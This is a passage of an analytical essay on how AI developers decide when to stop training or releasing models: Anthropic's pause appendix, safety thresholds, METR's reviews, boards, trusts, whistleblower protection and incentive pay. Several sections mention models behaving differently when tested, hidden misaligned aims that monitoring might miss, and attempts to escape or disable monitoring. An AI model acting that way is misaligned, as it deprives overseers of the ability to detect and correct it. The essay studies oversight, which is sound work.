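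These rules leave a large gap, because they don't require Anthropic to wait if rivals are close behind and even one of them is careless. That is the situation a race is most likely to produce. Two equally matched companies with the same appendix could each find that it didn't apply, because neither had a lead and neither had yet shown that its model was safe. In the first situation, the length of the lead also limits the delay, so a three-month lead allows at most about three months of extra safety work.

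The appendix also requires evidence about models that competitors may be keeping secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. That is reassuring about the company's intentions, but nobody can check whether it has kept a promise to consider pausing.

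### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics object to

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in, and they were ambiguous too.

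Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had come to favor competitiveness over safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

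In the policy, Anthropic also makes the common argument that less careful rivals could take the lead, and warns that a responsible developer would then lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics object that a promise to pause is only useful if it lasts until pausing requires a real sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before then. Employees, governments and competitors now have less reason to rely on the appendix, since Anthropic can rewrite that too. Its board must approve any change, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Critics also complain that no firm line remains, which is accurate for the more dangerous capabilities the old policy was supposed to prepare for, but slightly too strong overall, given the protections against biological weapons.

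The argument from ambiguity supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made, because a developer can respond to an unclear result by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, and it considers the cost reasonable. It also says the old policy led it to develop better filters.

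The argument about rivals is more persuasive, because a developer gives up a great deal when precaution means stopping altogether. One developer's restraint may still have some value, though Gan's race model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on how much.

Anthropic has slowed down without a rule requiring it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The promise to stop includes no measurement or threshold, so an outsider can't predict what would trigger it.

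### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026, over the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

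Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Two years at that rate give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because researchers also need chips and time for experiments.

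The speed-up in AI progress measured in the summer was very close to the threshold of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August report put it at less than 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. No method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer that needs months to prepare would do better to start preparing at 1.5.

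On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

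Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the removed evidence included forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish the results. These are sensible precautions, and analyzing the records could catch a model that misbehaves internally. But only the appendix can require a delay, and whether it does depends on Anthropic's evidence about its competitors.

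### How other frameworks treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

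This clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already download a capable hacking model, keeping a similar one from them prevents little harm. The clause makes much less sense for a model that might escape from OpenAI's computers, since a rival's dangerous model doesn't make a second one safer. If several developers adopt such clauses, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them, even if each of the others remains slightly more careful.

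Google DeepMind and Meta also made their 2025 frameworks depend on what other developers do, though in different parts. The table compares them with OpenAI's 2025 version, since revised, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Developer | What it does at the threshold | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security research, monitoring and reports once AI research is largely automated; delay in two situations | The duty to delay depends on how close and how careful rivals are |
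| OpenAI | Safeguards before release, and during development in the top category | It may relax its requirements after a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" risk if Meta can't reduce it | The threshold covers only harm that the model would "uniquely" make possible |

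Meta's framework had the clearest instruction to stop, but the word "uniquely" makes that instruction hard to trigger. Once one company has released a model that can help with an attack, a second model with the same ability may no longer count as uniquely able to help. A developer slightly behind the leader could therefore follow the rule and never have to stop.

### METR's review of the misalignment evidence

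Even a firm stopping condition works only if the evidence would reveal the danger. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that its tests were unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if they had. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

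In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

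METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. This makes the criticism more credible, although a longer investigation might have found evidence in Anthropic's favor as well as against it.

The reason for the low rating matters because models keep getting more capable. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that an early safety argument may rest heavily on what models can't do, but expects later ones to rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive. METR's doubts were about those later kinds of evidence. If METR is right, a model could become dangerous without the tests giving Anthropic a reason to stop.

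In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the whole field has this problem. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Until better measurements exist, stopping conditions for loss of control may have to rely on observable events, such as an escape or an attempt to disable monitoring. These are easier to recognize than a hidden aim, but the first one may already do harm.

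### How conditions fail

Some failures are visible in the wording of a framework, while others show up only in how a company uses it.

- The threshold is vague. Informed people look at the same result and can't agree whether the model has crossed the line, as happened with Anthropic's biological tests. Another sign is a company that describes its models as "approaching" a threshold for several releases in a row.
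- The test has become too easy. Once a model passes everything, staff have to replace scores with opinions. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey used as evidence on automated research was too small and too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from outside the report.
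- The test measures the danger too late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, then a week later added that this had already happened.
- The model behaves differently in tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. It shows when staff or customers meet behavior that the tests should have caught, or when a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.
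- A safeguard that the decision relies on has stopped working. The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the commentary on it. Regular tests of the safeguards themselves would reveal this sooner.
- The company edits the condition shortly before it would apply. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, rather than from the few employees able to steal a model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't distinguish it from lowering a bar that the company was about to miss.
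- The definition keeps moving. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date on which its August report assessed its models. The July change meant that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold had been difficult to define, and it declared the revised threshold met four months later, so the edits don't seem to have been a way of avoiding it. They do make it harder to compare one report with the next.
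- The threshold has no action attached. A company announces that it has crossed the line and promises more research and reporting, but no training run or release date changes.

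## Who can stop a project, and who can safely ask for it

A stopping condition works only if somebody applies it. That may be an engineer on call, a chief executive, or a director who sees the company a few times a year. The engineer can halt a run within minutes but answers to managers. Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they usually hear about a problem late and from the people who want to continue.

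### Stopping the line

In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord above the assembly line to signal a team leader, who comes over to help while the car keeps moving. The line stops automatically when the car reaches the end of that worker's area, unless they have fixed the problem and the leader has cancelled the signal. This is a form of stop-work authority, the right of anyone on a job to halt it without asking a manager first.

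Airlines have a similar rule for landings. Either pilot can call "go around", and the one flying must then abandon the landing and climb away, even if the call came from a junior colleague. Airlines also require crews to go around if the plane is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height, often 1,000 feet. But *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) found that crews did so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the other 97% landed without trouble, so crews learned that they could ignore the rule. The rule is weak because it relies on the people who want to land to interrupt the landing, whereas Toyota's line stops unless somebody acts.

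OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts is closer to Toyota's. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects it.

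The default matters because half an hour is often too short to find out what happened. Suppose 10 of 100 such alerts are real. In the time allowed, staff confirm four of the real ones and clear 70 of the false ones, which leaves 26 unresolved alerts, six of them real. Pausing by default stops six breaches that would otherwise continue, but it also causes 20 needless pauses. If each needless pause costs $500,000, the total is $10 million, so pausing by default is worthwhile if letting a breach continue does more than about $1.7 million of damage on average.

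The default also means that a junior engineer doesn't have to prove the danger, as the Challenger engineers had to. Under this default, a highest-priority alert would have required the on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue before the Hugging Face breach to rule out a real problem before letting it continue.

The rule could still fail as the landing rule did. The research team helps judge the alert, and the run that would be stopped may be its own. If most alerts are false, staff may start clearing them on little evidence. OpenAI could detect this by having someone outside the project re-examine a sample of cleared alerts. Its announcement also doesn't specify who may restart a paused run, which matters as much as who may stop it.

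### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Under Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. The company had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Kaplan had more standing than a hired safety manager, but he also had a large stake in the company and helped build its models.

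A safety head who reports to the chief executive can delay a release only as long as the chief executive agrees. The bodies above the chief executive are supposed to check that power.

| Body | Its main power | Known use | Who can replace its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards, up to halting a release | None made public | The nonprofit's board |
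| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Appoints and removes the directors of the business | Fired the chief executive in 2023, under an earlier structure, and took him back within days | The board itself |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Has elected directors; no publicly known removal | The trustees, who elect their successors |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and elect the other three directors | No publicly known use to stop a model | Nobody, while at least three remain in their joint company |

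### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities and a charity controlled the company. The attorneys general used this power to obtain written conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

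That last power is unusually strong, since the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. It is less clear whether the committee can also stop work inside the company. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the memorandum mentions only halting releases. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, which a power to halt releases might not cover.

On safety and security questions, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not investors' gains. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the business's. He can attend all of the business board's meetings and see what its directors see. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists the condition that, within a year, the nonprofit must have at least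 two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the business's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, isn't a member of the business's board either, but attends as a non-voting observer.

Most of the nonprofit's directors could still sit on the business's board as well. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that profits could influence directors who serve on both boards. The nonprofit's board also chooses the committee's members, though it must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority.

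Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask to delay a release until safeguards were ready, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee quietly obtains better safeguards or approves everything. It would help if the committee published the number of delays it has required, without naming the models.

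### What Anthropic's Trust can and can't do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust's special class of stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but generally carries no other vote. On those terms, the Trust can't order a halt to a training run. It would have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That process could change a policy over several months, but it is too slow to stop an escape in progress.

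The Trust may have more direct powers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under terms the company hasn't disclosed. Outsiders can't check which decisions these are because the trust agreement isn't public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

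Even the Trust's majority is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes an exception for one of the Trust's four seats, the "designated" seat. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. The founders elect three directors and the Trust freely chooses three, so this seat can decide who has the majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee, which is allowed because stock exchange rules exempt the company from having an independent one.

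Shareholders may also be able to change the Trust. Its designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise over time. They presented this as a failsafe against trustees who act badly. Critics see it as the structure's main weakness, because the same vote could remove trustees' powers when their decisions are right but expensive. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, so the Trust should gain influence in the long run.

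Such a structure depends heavily on who the trustees are. In October 2026 the four trustees came from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics, and Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company isn't fully independent of it. A waiting period before trustees can take such jobs would deal with that.

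Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This duty gives cautious directors a defense if investors sue them over a delay. It puts little pressure on careless directors, because the law accepts any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public harmed by a model can't use it to sue. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

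### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the right to do this, and investors had no vote. Four days later, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The board lost its power because the people it depended on could leave. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and firing Altman put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. If the directors had refused, they would have been running a company with hardly any staff.

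Money wasn't the only reason for the revolt. The directors barely explained their decision, many employees were loyal to Altman, and some people may have signed because their colleagues had. We can't tell how much each reason mattered. The case also doesn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the firing.

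A board that delays one model asks less of its employees than one that removes their chief executive, but it could meet the same resistance if the delay came just before a share sale or if a rival offered to hire the whole team. Directors who expect to use such a power would benefit from preparing an explanation that staff can check and knowing beforehand which senior people would carry out the order.

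The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who calls the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The old board's firing of Sam Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure supports Weissman's point. But the 2025 conditions add a means of enforcement that the old board lacked. California's attorney general can take a dispute over them to court, and employees can't defeat a court order by threatening to work for Microsoft.

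Anthropic's employees can leave, and they also have a formal say through the vote on the designated seat. Many of them hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, which could turn them against a Trust that wanted a long and expensive pause. They might equally side with the Trust, since many joined because of the company's reputation for safety. As far as the public record shows, executives rather than boards or trustees ordered the pauses and delays of 2026.

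### What it costs to speak up

Directors and trustees can act only on what they know, and employees often know first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. He said the shares he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise.

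In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

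The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who publishes confidential details of a dangerous model may help criminals or competitors, and may also be wrong. To reduce these risks, the letter made publication a last resort and accepted that people should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. But if employees have no right to publish, a company can acknowledge a warning and do nothing.

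### Which concerns the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about legal conduct. The federal bill would go further. The European Union has opened a channel for reporting breaches of its AI Act.

| Measure | Who it covers | Protected or accepted concerns | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
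| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, weak security that could let others take AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| The EU AI Office's reporting channel | People who know of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish |

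SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update them monthly on their reports, and brief directors every quarter. The briefings give directors information that managers might otherwise withhold.

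Suppose a tester believes that one week is too short to test a new model, as some OpenAI employees did with GPT-4o. SB 53 protects the tester if the rushed testing violates the developer's published safety framework, because the act requires developers to follow their frameworks. Otherwise, the tester needs reasonable cause to believe that the rush creates a specific danger of catastrophe, which is hard to show before testing is finished. The act may not cover a software engineer with the same worry, because assessing risk isn't part of their job. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer, but only for reporting a breach of the law. None of these measures clearly protects someone who tells a newspaper.

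Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. As of the page's June 2026 update, the Senate had done nothing with the bill since sending it to a committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

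The AI Office opened its channel in November 2025. It accepts only reports of breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover such reports from August 2026. That protection is useful even when the channel is anonymous, since a small team can often guess which of its members complained.

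### Do protection and rewards bring out more reports?

Evidence from other industries suggests that paying whistleblowers works better than only promising to protect them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Much health care fraud is against the government, and the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers in such cases a share of what the government recovers. Other differences between industries might explain part of the gap. Of the whistleblowing employees the researchers could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

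Dyck and colleagues found no increase in employees' share of the cases after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave staff of listed companies legal protection, but this is weak evidence because their data ended soon afterwards. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos provide better evidence on rewards in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), which used differences between court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more or less lucrative. They found that stronger incentives led to more suits and to a larger share that ended in settlements. That share would probably have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless complaints.

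The laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) is closer to the AI case because the misconduct in it helped the company and harmed the public. Rewards made participants more likely to report. Participants who knew that others would judge them were also more likely to report if the public understood the harm, but less likely if it did not. Few outsiders could recognize a hidden aim in a model, so the prospect of public judgment would tend to discourage an engineer from warning about one.

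People may file many reports without a reward if reporting protects them from a penalty they fear. Pilots, controllers and others send around 100,000 reports a year to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. NASA removes the names, so pilots don't have to trust the regulator. But most of these reports concern the writer's own mistake or a routine hazard, and accusing one's employer takes more courage.

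Rewards are harder to arrange for AI because they usually come out of a penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation, and 30% of that is $300,000, a small sum next to the shares of many AI employees. If the conduct is lawful, there is no penalty to share. A government could instead pay from a fixed fund for information that leads a developer to fix a serious danger, but somebody would have to judge what the information was worth. SB 53 and the federal bill offer no rewards, so an employee who comes forward gets at best their job, their pay and some compensation. (How companies themselves might reward caution through bonuses is a separate matter.)

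### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator working inside a developer can speak up without risking shares in the company. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access" to its models. This access lets an evaluator study a model during training and internal use, instead of receiving a nearly finished version a week before release.

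As Johnson describes the arrangement, evaluators have access but cannot stop a run. They can warn managers, and perhaps the board or the public, depending on what they may disclose under their contracts. Anthropic chose them and can presumably end the arrangement. METR has shown in its reviews that it will criticize Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided how much of METR's evidence on research acceleration to make public. Accenture has a different conflict of interest, because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

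American nuclear power plants have had inspectors working on site daily since the late 1970s. These inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant unannounced. They report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which pays them and moves them to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Inspectors don't normally shut down reactors themselves, but the commission can order a shutdown. No comparable agency can act on the findings of Anthropic's evaluators. The White House accord provides for audits, but these can lead to a model being stopped only if someone has the authority to act on the findings. Amodei has suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause is warranted.

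## Paying people and teams for caution

Someone who stops an unsafe release often loses money by doing so, even if the law protects their job. A developer could make up that loss, but bonuses tend to reward what managers can count, which includes launches but not the accidents that careful testing prevented.

### Why launch bonuses crowd out testing

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. Suppose an engineer divides the week between preparing a launch and looking for faults. On a flat salary, the engineer may do a reasonable amount of both, out of interest or professional pride. If the company adds a launch bonus, every hour spent looking for faults costs the engineer part of that bonus, so the engineer shifts some of those hours to the launch.

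The model also shows when such a bonus is a mistake. Let *b* be the value to the company of an extra hour on the launch, *u* the value of an hour of looking for faults, and *k* the hours of looking for faults that the engineer drops for each hour added to the launch. The bonus helps only if *b* is greater than *k* × *u*. If an hour on the launch is worth $200, an hour of looking for faults is worth $500, and the engineer drops half an hour for each hour added, the company gains $200 and loses $250. It would do better to pay a flat salary, even though it can measure launches perfectly well.

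In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. Workers gave up some quality for quantity, though the effect was statistically significant only among those paid a flat base rate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job, so that people on fixed pay do the work that is hard to measure. For an AI developer, this means paying testers differently from builders. The LessWrong post *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* argues that shares give people who assess risk a conflict of interest. One reader objected that AI companies may not have enough cash, but this is a weak objection for the richest of them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and paying 100 evaluators that much in cash would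 cost $150 million a year. OpenAI still included equity when it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025).

Giving safety work to a separate team doesn't change what the builders want, and the builders still make many of the decisions that affect safety. Sharma warns that a safety team can end up arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch.

### How large a reward for bad news?

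Suppose a team leader learns that a model is unsafe and nobody else knows yet. A launch would pay the leader $400,000. If the leader stays silent, there is a 60% chance that the model launches and a 40% chance that someone discovers the problem first, in which case the company claws back $200,000 of pay it has already awarded. On average, staying silent earns the leader 0.6 × $400,000 − 0.4 × $200,000, or $160,000. A leader who cares only about money will report the problem only if the reward for reporting is higher than that. The reward must also stay below the $400,000 that a sound project earns, or teams will cancel good work.

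In practice the upper limit is lower, because few sound projects are certain to launch. One with a 30% chance of launching is worth $120,000 to its leader, who would gain by calling it unsafe and collecting a reward of $170,000. The size of this problem depends on how likely the company is to discover a danger that nobody reports:

| Chance of discovery | Value of staying silent | Sound projects a leader would gain by cancelling, if the reward just exceeds that value |
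|---|---|---|
| 10% | $340,000 | Those with less than an 85% chance of launching |
| 40% | $160,000 | Those with less than a 40% chance |
| 60% | $40,000 | Those with less than a 10% chance |

Better detection therefore lowers the reward the company has to pay and makes false alarms less tempting. A larger clawback does the same. With a clawback of $600,000, staying silent is worth nothing on average, even at the original 40% chance of discovery.

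The company can also have someone outside the team confirm the danger before it pays. But a leader with a reasonable worry that might be wrong would then have little reason to speak up. Paying a smaller sum for any well-argued warning would help, as would letting the team earn its launch bonus later if it fixes the model.

A leader who owns shares has more to gain by staying silent. If the leader also owns $3 million of shares that would rise by 10% after a launch, the shares add $300,000 to the gain from silence, bringing it to $340,000.

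### Bonuses for ending projects at X

X, the Alphabet division that tries out ambitious technologies, rewards teams that end their own projects. Its head, Astro Teller, explained in Stanford eCorner's *Celebrating Failure as Success* (2016) that X brings these teams on stage. They also get applause from colleagues, a bonus and a holiday, according to a Chinese-language post by Google (2016). Teller thinks the reward works only if people feel they are moving on to something better, rather than being forced to give up.

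One such team worked on Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The team stopped work in 2016 after concluding that the fuel would cost too much, and every member received a bonus.

The Foghorn team behaved as X hoped, but nobody has compared X's teams with similar teams that had no such reward. Money also doesn't remove all the pain of stopping. In X's *Moonshot Compost*, a project leader describes winding down their own project as the most painful process of their career.

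X's projects also differ from frontier models. DLD News reports that X keeps their early budgets low and expects teams to kill ideas as fast as possible. Ending a project that won't work saves Alphabet money, whereas a developer that rewards its team for stopping a dangerous but saleable model pays for the reward and loses the sales.

### Microsoft and Boeing

In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. A government review board blamed avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. Microsoft responded in 2024 by tying part of its top executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual part of their bonuses would depend only on security in the fiscal year starting that July.

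Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, a page of pay data on Microsoft's chief executive, shows that operational goals, including security, decided 30% of his cash bonus that year. Security made up a third of that, or 10% of the bonus, which was $750,000 of a $7.5 million target. His total pay was about $96.5 million, so a score of zero on security would have cost him roughly 1% of it.

Microsoft's board also graded generously, scoring Nadella's operational goals at 151.67% of target and another executive's at 156.67%, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*. Each score combines security with products, customers and culture, so we can't tell from it how either executive did on security. Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, but Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes the drop to weaker Xbox revenue.

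Microsoft put far more work into security, and reported in 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it. It had good reason to do this even without the bonuses, because it risked losing government customers. In July 2025 attackers still broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. The software was older than the pay scheme, so the attack is only weak evidence against the scheme.

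Boeing also gave safety a small weight when it first added product safety and quality to its bonus plan, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. By 2022, product safety and quality were among several operational goals that together decided a quarter of the annual bonus score, and financial results decided the rest. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

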